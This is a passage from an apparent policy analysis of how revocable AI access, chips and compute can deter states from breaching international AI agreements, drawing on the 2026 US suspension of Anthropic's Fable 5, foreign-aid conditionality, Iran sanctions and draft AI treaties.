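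An AI agreement could make withdrawal of access more precise by giving each member's ministries, universities and companies named accounts. If a member breached the agreement, the provider could close only that member's accounts. Excluding all of that state's citizens would be much harder, because some live abroad or use the model through foreign software.

Nationality is also a poor indicator of who is dangerous. Christakis points out that the order did not affect American cybercriminals but would have barred a French or British engineer protecting a hospital. Cutting off a whole state would make more sense under a treaty, because the state itself would have broken its promise. But the provider might still want to exempt hospitals or network defenders, which it could do only if it could identify their accounts.

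### What users lost and what it cost Anthropic

Customers kept the code, reports and other work Fable 5 had already produced for them, and they could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that sessions in progress failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said those affected included British hospitals, companies and researchers.

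A week after the suspension, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) judged that Europe was not much worse off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was roughly as capable as Fable 5, was still available, and so were open models only months behind. Cyberdefence was the main exception, because some of that work needed the strongest model. The article adds that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services.

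Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The episode is a better test of how fast a provider can withdraw access than of how much harm withdrawal can do. In the running example, access is worth $6 million a year more to the recipient than its best substitute. An 18-day suspension would cost the recipient about $0.3 million, far too little to deter a breach that would gain it $10 million.

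Anthropic had more at stake than most of its customers. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Bove notes that the government's power to turn off its models was a risk to those plans. While the controls lasted, the forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days later was about $627 billion. After the government lifted them, this rose to about $720 billion, while the middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, and Anthropic's actual loss of revenue may have been quite different.

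The US government decided on the suspension, but Anthropic lost the sales. A government in that position loses less by cutting off access than a company that has to give up its own fees. The government still had something to lose, because, as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### A "kill switch" against Europe?

Many European politicians saw the suspension as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology that Europe relied on. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the suspension to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. His rivals Jordan Bardella and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who agree on little else, also treated it as a threat to French independence.

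France's official advisers on AI responded within three days. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argued that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical and that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal. The council wanted Europe to attract engineers from abroad, develop its own leading models and build computing power that would not serve only American companies. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners.

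At their summit in Évian, France, that week, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" keep access to the restricted models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The scheme would have given allies a recognised status, but would not necessarily have guaranteed them continued access.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington was aiming at Europe. He cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included. When the company refused, officials needed a legal power they could use at once. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. The government also has no power to recall AI software as it can recall a medicine. Export control was the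 quickest tool available, he argues, and the order applied to foreigners because export control law does. As a result, Americans lost the models as well.

This account of the first two weeks is convincing, although it depends on press reports of private conversations. It explains less well how access returned. The government let American organisations use Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when the controls ended. Officials may have found it easier to vet organisations they already knew, but foreign cyberdefenders still had to wait longer.

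For a state deciding how far to rely on foreign AI, the motive for the suspension matters less than the fact that the state can lose access without having broken any rule. Christakis accepts this and describes the dependence as real and shared by countries far beyond Europe. He criticises the secrecy and the 90-minute ultimatum and recommends agreeing on better procedures, but he thinks giving up the models would only weaken Europe's defences.

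### Did recipients reduce their dependence?

A state that loses access without having breached the treaty has a reason to find other suppliers, which would make it harder to punish later. It is hard to tell whether European governments and companies had responded this way by December 2026, because many of the steps that look like a response began before the June suspension.

The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. It aimed for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, and one of its proposals would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not settled how to finance this, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign* (Nolan, 2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands had already taken Microsoft products off public-sector systems,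 and the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one. American tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland had given them reason enough to worry about depending on the United States.

Mistral, the French developer often named as a beneficiary of the suspension, was already growing quickly before it. Its annualized revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million in a year, a figure NeuronFeed dates to February 2026. The Decoder attributes much of that growth to fears that US foreign policy would separate the American and European technology industries. By 16 June, Mistral was also reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors, in talks that probably began before the suspension four days earlier.

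The proposals that clearly responded to the suspension were modest. By 30 June, Austria was urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving an American company's servers to Europe would probably not put them beyond American law, since the controls that Lutnick lifted also covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country. It might still help, because a company that needed European data centres would have more to lose from a cut-off and more reason to lobby against one.

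The EU's most concrete step was to move closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that the EU's negotiator, Roberto Viola, wanted guaranteed access to American chips and models above all else but did not get even an informal promise. By October, the EU and Canada were looking for ways to strengthen their bargaining position together and explore alternatives to American AI. Reiners also expects cheap Chinese models to tempt European users, but this forecast is not evidence that Europeans have adopted them.

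Within days, Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that some companies were reconsidering their reliance on closed models. But the move to Chinese models that the House committees investigated was already under way in April, before the suspension. Other customers kept buying Anthropic's models. By September AWS was offering the next version, Fable 5.1, on its cloud for the US government (AWS (2026)), though availability does not show how many agencies use it.

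The Pentagon made the largest reported move away from Anthropic. In mid-June it said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). This followed the dispute over military use, not the export order, so it isn't evidence that the suspension drove customers away, but it does suggest that a very large organisation can change suppliers within months if it is determined to.

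The June suspension gave European governments a new argument for reducing their dependence on American AI and led them to make guaranteed access a priority in their talks with Washington. The evidence does not show that they now depend on American AI less than they would have otherwise. There appears to be no public record of a government cancelling a contract for American models because of the suspension, or of one finishing a replacement.

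A short suspension would not by itself justify much spending on alternatives. In the earlier example, a one in ten yearly risk of a permanent, groundless cut-off reduced the present value of access by about $14 million. If each cut-off lasted only 18 days, the same risk would reduce it by about $0.2 million. A recipient that spends heavily on substitutes must therefore fear a longer cut-off, or one at a particularly bad time, such as during a cyberattack. The June order may have made both seem more likely, since it came without notice and nobody knew at first how long it would last.

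American officials have acted on the same reasoning about chips. Reiners reports that in 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it thought a shortage would only lead customers to buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. But China had faced chip controls for years, while Europe lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and had close substitutes throughout. New data centres and models also take years to build, so even a strong European response would have produced few results by December.

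## Will a provider withdraw access after a breach, and only after a breach?

The foreign users who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had broken no agreement, so they could not have kept their access by behaving better. The threat to withdraw access deters a breach only if the recipient believes it will lose access if it breaks the agreement and keep it otherwise. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro wrote that America's opponents must expect punishment "if and only if they defy us".

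Doubt about the reward weakens the deterrent in the same way as doubt about whether the agreement will last. Let w be the chance each year that the provider permanently ends access although the recipient has complied. The threat then deters a breach if

p(v − u)d(1 − w)/(1 − d(1 − w)) > G.

In the running example, the recipient would gain $10 million from a breach and has an even chance of losing access afterwards. Its expected loss is $12 million if w, the yearly risk of a groundless cut-off, is zero, $9.9 million if w is 4 per cent and $7.7 million if w is 10 per cent. Even a 4 per cent risk therefore makes the expected loss too small to deter the breach.

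### Why a provider might overlook a breach

A company that cuts off a state loses the fees that state pays. A government may be reluctant to harm patients or schoolchildren who had no part in the breach, or may need the recipient's support on another issue. Foreign aid donors have faced similar pressures for decades and have often kept paying.

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, studied about 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments receive money in return for economic reforms. He found no correlation between governments' reforms and the share of the promised money they received during the period set for those reforms, so governments that did not reform received about as large a share as those that did.

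Svensson blames the way donors budget. A parliament or head office first sets aside a sum for each country, and the officials responsible for that country later decide whether to pay it. By then the money usually has no other use, so withholding it saves nothing, and unspent money may lead to a smaller budget next year. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) cites a study of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, which found that many country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well people's past projects had performed.

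Outsiders also press donors to pay. The economist Ravi Kanbur represented the World Bank in Ghana when the government had not met the conditions of a loan. The bank released the money after companies and other donors lobbied for it. *Company interests and foreign aid policy* (Villanger, 2004) quotes Kanbur's account of the lobbying. The companies were concerned that the government might not pay them on time without the loan, and the other donors wanted to spend their own contributions before the financial year ended.

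Villanger's model shows how a recipient could create this pressure deliberately. Two donors each have a company that wants a share of a construction contract from the recipient. If a donor withholds aid, its company can keep a share only by moving some planned investment out of the donor's country. Both companies would rather do this than lose the contract, and both donors care more about the investment than about the broken conditions. Both donors therefore pay the aid, and the recipient carries out no reforms. Without the companies, the donors would withhold aid unless the recipient reformed, so it would reform. An AI recipient could do something similar by ordering data centres from companies in the provider's country.

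The evidence from aid does not rule out that conditions sometimes work. Svensson calls his result preliminary. A government may also reform because it fears losing aid, even if donors rarely withdraw it. Villanger notes that governments met about 80 per cent of the macroeconomic conditions in 170 programmes supported by the International Monetary Fund between 1992 and 1998, but nobody knows how many of those governments would have adopted the same policies without the loans. The threat to withdraw aid seems hardest to sustain for a donor acting alone, as FREE Policy Briefs points out.

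### One budget for several recipients

Svensson's remedy is to give withheld money another use. A donor would promise $300 million to a group of three countries, instead of $100 million to each, and divide it later according to how well each had performed. Paying a government that had not reformed would then mean paying less to one that had. The donor could also compare the three, so if a drought set all of them back, the donor would not mistake the damage for one government's lack of effort.

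*The Political Economy of Multilateral Aid Funds*, by Dreher, Simon and Valasek, presents a related model in which several donors share a fund and bargain over how to divide it after seeing what the recipients have done. The recipients then compete for the money, and they compete harder if the donors decide by majority vote.

Scarce computing power suits this remedy well. Suppose a provider rents out 30,000 chips as metered compute, divided equally among three members. If one member breaks the agreement, the provider can reassign that member's 10,000 chips to the other two, who can start using them the same day. The provider loses nothing by doing this, and the compliant members have a reason to push for the penalty, unlike the companies in Ghana, which pushed against it.

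A provider with spare computing power cannot make up for closing an API account by selling the freed capacity, because the other members could already buy more access if they wanted it. If a recipient pays $10 million a year in fees and costs $4 million a year to serve, closing its account costs the provider $6 million a year. A provider that is short of machines can give the capacity to another customer. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026, so it could have replaced any customer it cut off.

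Donors can rank reformers, as in Svensson's scheme, but an AI agreement would need a different rule, because a ranking would penalise whichever member came last even if every member kept its promises. It would be better to share the pool equally among the members that comply. Even then, if all three members broke the agreement together, the provider would have no compliant member left to give the chips to. Svensson's critics raise a similar objection about collusion between aid recipients. They also expect managers in aid agencies to resist a reform that reduces their discretion.

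A more serious drawback of a shared pool is that rivals gain if the provider cuts off an honest member, so they have a reason to accuse that member falsely or to read an ambiguous inspection report against it. Williamson advised a king to offer a hostage that the captor would not want to keep, but every other member of the pool wants computing power.

### Why a recipient might doubt the reward

Researchers on military and economic threats call a promise not to punish a state that complies an assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A strong state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make another demand once the first is met. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving states alone after they comply.

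They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed, and threatened to challenge American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

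| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | Belief in China's assurance (0 to 4) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was stronger | Up 0.40 | Down 0.18 | Down 0.18 |
| China had kept its earlier deal | No clear change | Up 0.34 | Down 0.29 |

Overall, Chinese strength made people more willing to give in, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. A record of restraint made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist and did not make the threat less believable. This suggests that an AI provider can treat compliant members well without looking reluctant to punish a breach.

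The survey is limited evidence about AI agreements. Its respondents were members of the public, not officials, and they were reacting to a military threat from a rival. Losing access to a service is a milder punishment, and a recipient that has dealt with a provider for years can judge it by much more than one past episode.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) applied the idea of assurance to the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, and *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) added cases from South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Pauly recalls the fool in *King Lear*, whose masters whip him for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for saying nothing, so he says what he likes.

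Pauly gives three reasons why a state may suffer the punishment even after it gives in. The other side may have several demands and keep up the pressure until the state has met them all. Several governments may be making threats, so satisfying one does not stop the others. And a concession may reveal something that prompts new threats, as when a state admits to a weapons programme that nobody had proved.

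All three could arise under an AI agreement. A provider might want a recipient to limit its training runs and also to stop buying Chinese chips. A company might promise continued access, and its government might then order a cut-off. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run might find an unrelated military project. Pauly recommends tying each punishment to a single demand, showing control over anyone else who could impose it, and telling the state in advance what the other side already knows about it.

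### Sanctions relief for Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. In January 2016, after IAEA inspectors had confirmed these steps, the other parties lifted many of their economic sanctions.

The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran twice held slightly too much heavy water in 2016 and corrected the excess both times. President Donald Trump nevertheless announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement, and by November it had restored its sanctions.

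Trump objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Later in May his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, most of which went well beyond the agreement. Iran could not have kept the sanctions relief by following the rules more carefully, because the Trump administration now wanted a different agreement. This is the first of the problems Pauly describes, in which a state uses one punishment to press several demands.

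Sanctions relief was a revocable benefit, while some of what Iran gave up was hard to recover quickly. Iran kept the money it had already received, but most of the expected trade and investment stopped. It stayed within the nuclear limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. The United States had already imposed the penalty, so it had little left to threaten except new sanctions or force.

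The European parties wanted to keep the agreement but could not protect their companies from American sanctions. The French energy company Total, for example, gave up a large gas project in Iran. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few central hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or block others from using it. One of their main cases is SWIFT, a company in Belgium whose messaging system banks use for international payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, reconnected many of them after the nuclear agreement, and suspended some again in November 2018 under American pressure.

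AI also has hubs, including a small number of cloud companies and chip designers. A recipient may have a sound promise from a European provider whose service runs on an American cloud, but that promise will be worth little if the US government can order the cloud company to stop hosting the service.

### Hold-up between states

A state that fears hold-up may refuse a useful arrangement. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) studies this problem in trade. If a company builds a factory to supply one foreign market, the government there can threaten to close the market unless the company's government makes a political concession. A company that foresees this may never build the factory.

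Carnegie argues that the World Trade Organization (WTO) reduces this fear by helping to enforce trade agreements. If so, membership should help most where states have the most reason to distrust each other. She found that membership increased trade most between states that differed in power, type of government and alliances. It also increased investment in fixed capital, and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts. These findings support the theory more than a general rise in trade would, although states that join the WTO may also be improving their relations in other ways.

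The danger is greatest when one side depends much more on the trade than the other, as Bulgaria did on trade with Germany in the 1930s. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) measures a country's power over another by the imbalance in their dependence on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace.

Dennis and colleagues at GovAI warn that states with advanced AI could use benefit sharing to coerce others. These states could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Or they could offer access on good terms, wait until recipients depended on it, then threaten to revoke it. Dennis and colleagues also expect recipients to doubt promises of help, since only a handful of rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in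 aid. They want any promise of AI benefits to include credible assurances, but leave the form of those assurances to future negotiations.

### Does easy withdrawal defeat itself?

If a provider can easily withdraw a benefit, its threat to do so after a breach is more believable, but its assurance that it won't do so unless there is a breach may be less believable. A wary recipient will then rely less on the benefit, and so lose less if the provider withdraws it.

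Suppose the recipient in the running example can make either deep or light use of the service. Deep use means rebuilding its public services around the model, which costs $11 million now and makes access worth $6 million a year more than the substitute. Light use costs nothing to set up but makes access worth only $3 million a year more than the substitute. A breach would still gain the recipient $10 million and carry a 50% chance of losing access. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

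| Yearly risk of a groundless cut-off | Net value of deep use | Net value of light use | Recipient's choice | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 12.0 | Deep | 12.0 |
| 1% | 11.8 | 11.4 | Deep | 11.4 |
| 2% | 10.8 | 10.9 | Light | 5.4 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 9.5 | Light | 4.8 |

With a 2 per cent risk, the threat would still deter a recipient that had chosen deep use, since its expected loss would be $10.9 million. But at that risk the recipient prefers light use, which halves its expected loss.

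Suppose the provider makes withdrawal easier by removing a slow review. The chance of a cut-off after a breach rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the yearly risk of a groundless one rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The recipient switches to light use, so its expected loss from a breach falls from $11.4 million to $8.6 million, even though a cut-off is more likely. This loss is too small to deter the recipient from cheating.

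If the recipient has already spent the $11 million, however, deep use costs it nothing extra, and its expected loss from a breach would be $17.1 million, easily enough to deter a breach. A provider therefore has a reason to seem dependable until the recipient has invested, and only then to make withdrawal easier. Dennis and colleagues describe this danger, and a recipient that foresees it will choose light use from the start.

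The Iranian case gives some support to this reasoning. Many large European banks stayed away from Iran even while the nuclear agreement was in force, partly because they feared future American penalties. Iran therefore gained less from sanctions relief than it had hoped, and had less to lose when the relief ended. Carnegie's finding on investment is consistent with this. But Europe has not measurably reduced its use of American AI since the June suspension, so recipients may accept some risk when the service is better than the alternatives.

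The trade-off also depends on why withdrawal is easy. In his doctoral dissertation, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly questioned the view that a more believable threat must mean a less believable assurance. A provider may be able to close an account in one second but have authority to do so only after a proven breach. A recipient has little reason to fear that speed, and more reason to fear a slow provider that can withdraw access for any reason.

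The cost of withdrawal also affects both beliefs. An API company that would lose $6 million a year by closing an account is unlikely to close it without cause, but may also ignore a breach. A provider of scarce compute with a queue of customers will readily punish a breach, but little stops it from inventing one. Svensson's remedy therefore makes the penalty more believable but somewhat weakens the assurance that access will continue if there is no breach. An agreement would do better to make withdrawal costly only when there has been no breach.

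### Fixed triggers and outside judges

A fixed trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that ends access when a specified event occurs. It can support both the belief that a provider will withdraw access after a breach and the belief that it will do so only after a breach. A government under pressure from its companies can reply that it has no choice, and a recipient knows what it has to avoid.

Triggers work best for events that both sides can see, such as a member's refusal to admit inspectors by a given date. They are less useful when the parties disagree about what happened or how serious it was. The United States and Anthropic disagreed for weeks about whether a jailbreak was dangerous, and no simple rule could have settled that. The provider also should not be the only party able to observe the event. If the trigger is a limit on metered compute and only the provider keeps the records,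 the provider can falsely claim that the recipient exceeded the limit.

The Iran agreement had a strong procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but it did not protect Iran if another party did. Under this procedure, called snapback, any other party could report serious non-compliance by Iran to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Nothing comparable stopped the United States from restoring its own sanctions in 2018, and Iran's only remedy was to stop complying too.

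The inspectors in Iran were in effect outside judges, and their reports did not bind the United States. A ruling protects a recipient only if it changes what the provider can do or what it loses by withdrawing access. For example, an international body could hold some of the keys to licensed chips, or hold money that the provider would forfeit if it cut off access without grounds. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) shows in a model that conditional aid can be made credible by paying the donor amounts that depend on the recipient's policies. An AI agreement could similarly reward a provider for withdrawing access after a proven breach and charge it for doing so without one.

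A modest delay while a tribunal considers a case need not ruin the deterrent. Suppose the recipient in the original example keeps its access for an extra year before the tribunal rules. A cut-off would then cost it $19.2 million instead of $24 million, and the chance of a cut-off would have to rise only from 50 to just over 52 per cent to keep the breach unprofitable. The tribunal would make up for the delay if it made the provider slightly more likely to act, and it would also give the recipient less reason to fear a groundless cut-off.

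A harder problem is that a powerful state may stop accepting an outside judge. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has been unable to work since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics*, an opinion article, says that recent American agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia limit their use of WTO dispute settlement, and argues that small states risk political and economic retaliation if they bring a case. An outside judge is therefore most useful between states of similar strength, or when the provider needs the agreement enough to accept a ruling against it.

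A judge can protect only the benefits the agreement covers, even if the provider obeys its rulings. Carnegie's *Power Plays* (2015) extends her argument about the WTO to coercive diplomacy in general. David Singer, a political scientist who reviewed the book, concludes from it that the WTO's success in protecting trade led states to apply pressure through aid, regulation and military intervention instead. Similarly, a provider that could no longer threaten to cut off a recipient's AI access might threaten to cut off its chip imports.

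## What do existing proposals for AI agreements offer, and how revocable is it?

Proposals for AI agreements differ in how much a member could lose by breaking the rules. Those most concerned with misuse mainly offer new chips and supervised access, which a provider can stop supplying. Those written on behalf of countries without advanced AI ask for open models, local computing power and skills, most of which a country would keep if it broke the rules.

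### Chips for states that follow the rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with its safety standards. A state that failed would get no more chips, but the exporters could reassess it "if the country comes into compliance", which would give it a reason to do so.

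Only a few states would have to cooperate for the cut-off to work. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also argues that chips are "hard to stockpile", because new generations replace them within years or even months. This argument applies well to a state that wants to train the most capable models, but less well to one that only wants to run existing models.

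Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most capable AI models. Members would use them through an API or through licensed operators in their own countries. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, but some partners could retaliate if it treated them unfairly. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield suggests that allies left out of an American project could put their chip factories, researchers and energy into a rival one. He considers this a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

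*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a wider choice of benefits. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits and stop non-members from undermining the rules. Countries that would otherwise gain little from AI could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, skills training and cash. A provider could end the access and the reserved capacity at any time, but the recipient would keep the cash and the skills. The recipient would keep an adapted model only if it held the weights.

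O'Keefe recognises the danger of giving too many lasting benefits, since a recipient might break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets (e.g., compute and model weights)". Benefits therefore have to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". O'Keefe leaves this design problem for others to solve, and admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

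Under *Chips for Peace*, a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from "frontier AI hardware and software". Expulsion is a heavy penalty, so members may hesitate to use it for a small breach. Schelling warned of the same problem with threats to end all foreign aid. Expulsion would also leave the state with the chips it already had, unless they had a lock.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

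*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of much more powerful AI. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴.

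Members would receive security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Under Article I, only members could own or operate AI chips that might be dangerous without supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The chips could remain privately owned.

The draft treats chips differently from the equipment that makes them. A sale of chips between members "has a presumption of approval", but a sale of chip-making equipment needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The stricter rule for equipment is sensible. If a state buys chips and later leaves, the other members can still refuse to sell it more, but a state with its own chip factory may be able to make replacements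 itself.

Chips are harder to revoke once they have been delivered. Scher and colleagues want members to gather them in a limited number of places, partly so that other members could disable them if a state persisted in breaking the treaty. For example, the treaty might require that inspectors be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A member's own data centre would then be something like a hostage in Kronman's narrow sense, since the other members could disable it but could not easily use it. But disabling chips in a country that resisted would take sabotage or force, unlike closing an account.

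The draft allows this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. It acknowledges that a state with chips might break out quickly, and that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay a breakout by a decade or more.

Smaller members would depend on two powerful governments. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that approves chip transfers. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. If each government independently had a 10 per cent chance a year of permanently cutting off a member that had done nothing wrong, that member's yearly risk of being cut off would be 19 per cent. With the usual discount factor of 0.8, a benefit worth $10 million a year would have a present value of about $18 million, compared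 with $26 million if only one government could block it.

The threat of losing access would also have little effect on the two governments with vetoes, since both have their own chips and models. The main deterrent for each would be the fear that the other would resume development too.

### What a halt does to access

A successful halt would make benefits lose their value more slowly. If nobody were training better models, a recipient with a copy of the weights could use it indefinitely without falling behind. The provider would have no updates to withhold as a penalty, so handing over the weights would permanently give up its leverage.

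API access, by contrast, might deter a breach for longer, because the halt would stop rival models from catching up. This depends largely on whether the halt also covers research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would match one trained with a hundred times as many after about four years. The provider's lead would therefore still shrink if the treaty limited only calculations. The draft treaty would also ban the research that produces such gains and require larger permitted training runs to use only approved methods.

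The treaty would not remove existing open models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using these open models, so they try only to prevent large modifications. A state expelled from the treaty could still fall back on them.

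### Access that members would keep

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, takes the perspective of countries without frontier developers. It proposes binding rules only for extreme dangers, such as loss of control over advanced systems or their use to make biological weapons. Stauffacher argues that most states will reject even these rules unless the same bargain includes access. According to a UN advisory body, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance in 2024.

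Stauffacher suggests three ways for countries to gain access. They could get help adapting open models to their own languages and needs, share regional computing centres, and use open models that development banks help fund. One example of an open model is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers have published its weights, training data and methods.

Nobody can withdraw an open model from a state that has downloaded it. Non-members can download it too, so it gives states no direct reason to join an agreement, although funding and help with adapting the model could. Access to a regional computing centre can be revoked, because its managers can close a member's account. But if the state hosting the centre breaks the rules, the other members may lose access instead.

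Stauffacher wants access to be "real, funded, and early, rather than a promissory note", because many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly shared the peaceful technology they had promised. Early delivery would make the offer more believable but leave less to withhold after a breach.

The loss of deterrence may matter little for most of the states Stauffacher has in mind. The binding rules would cover only models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and also showed exceptional abilities. A country without a large stock of advanced chips could not train such a model, so it would have little chance to break the central rule. Its main duties would probably be to refuse to host a forbidden project and to stop chips from being smuggled through its ports. States rich enough to build large data centres are harder cases, because they could break the rule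 and have less need of shared computing power.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* aims for both lasting capacity and safety. Adan and colleagues define benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The two aims are compatible when the benefit is a crop-disease model or a university course, but they conflict when a state asks for the weights of a general model that could also help someone make a weapon.

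### Permission that can be paused

Another kind of benefit is permission to develop AI that the agreement would otherwise forbid. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which would let developers exceed a set amount of training computation only if they passed audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could "pause development if risks are unacceptable".

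A pause would stop further training but leave the developer with its chips and finished models. It would also depend on the level of risk rather than on whether a member had broken its promises, so a state that followed every rule could still lose permission to continue training if its new model proved unexpectedly dangerous. That may be the right decision, but a state deciding whether to join would count it as one more way to lose the benefit without a breach.

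Some earlier proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow the largest training runs only in a joint international laboratory. One sets the threshold at 10²³ calculations and another at 10²⁴. If the laboratory shared its models only with members, expulsion could be a heavy penalty, because no member could lawfully supply an equally powerful new model. An expelled state would have to rely on older models, non-members or a forbidden project of its own.

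### An agreement that ends after five years

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits on AI. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

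The proposal includes no shared computing power or models. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Losing a good reputation might be a weak penalty, because a good reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

Adding API access to such an agreement would not help much. In the running example, access deterred the breach only if at least nine years of supply remained afterwards. A state that broke a five-year agreement in its first year would have four years of access left to lose. Its expected loss would be $7.1 million, less than the $10 million it would gain. Even if everyone knew that the two-year extension would follow, the expected loss would be $8.9 million. Finke also warns that developers who expect the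 limits to expire may spend the last years preparing to expand.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond to a non-member that was catching up. A recipient planning to leave could use those months to build a data centre or collect the model's outputs. If the provider left, four months might be too short for the recipient to replace the service, as DoorDash's six-month estimate for one model suggests.

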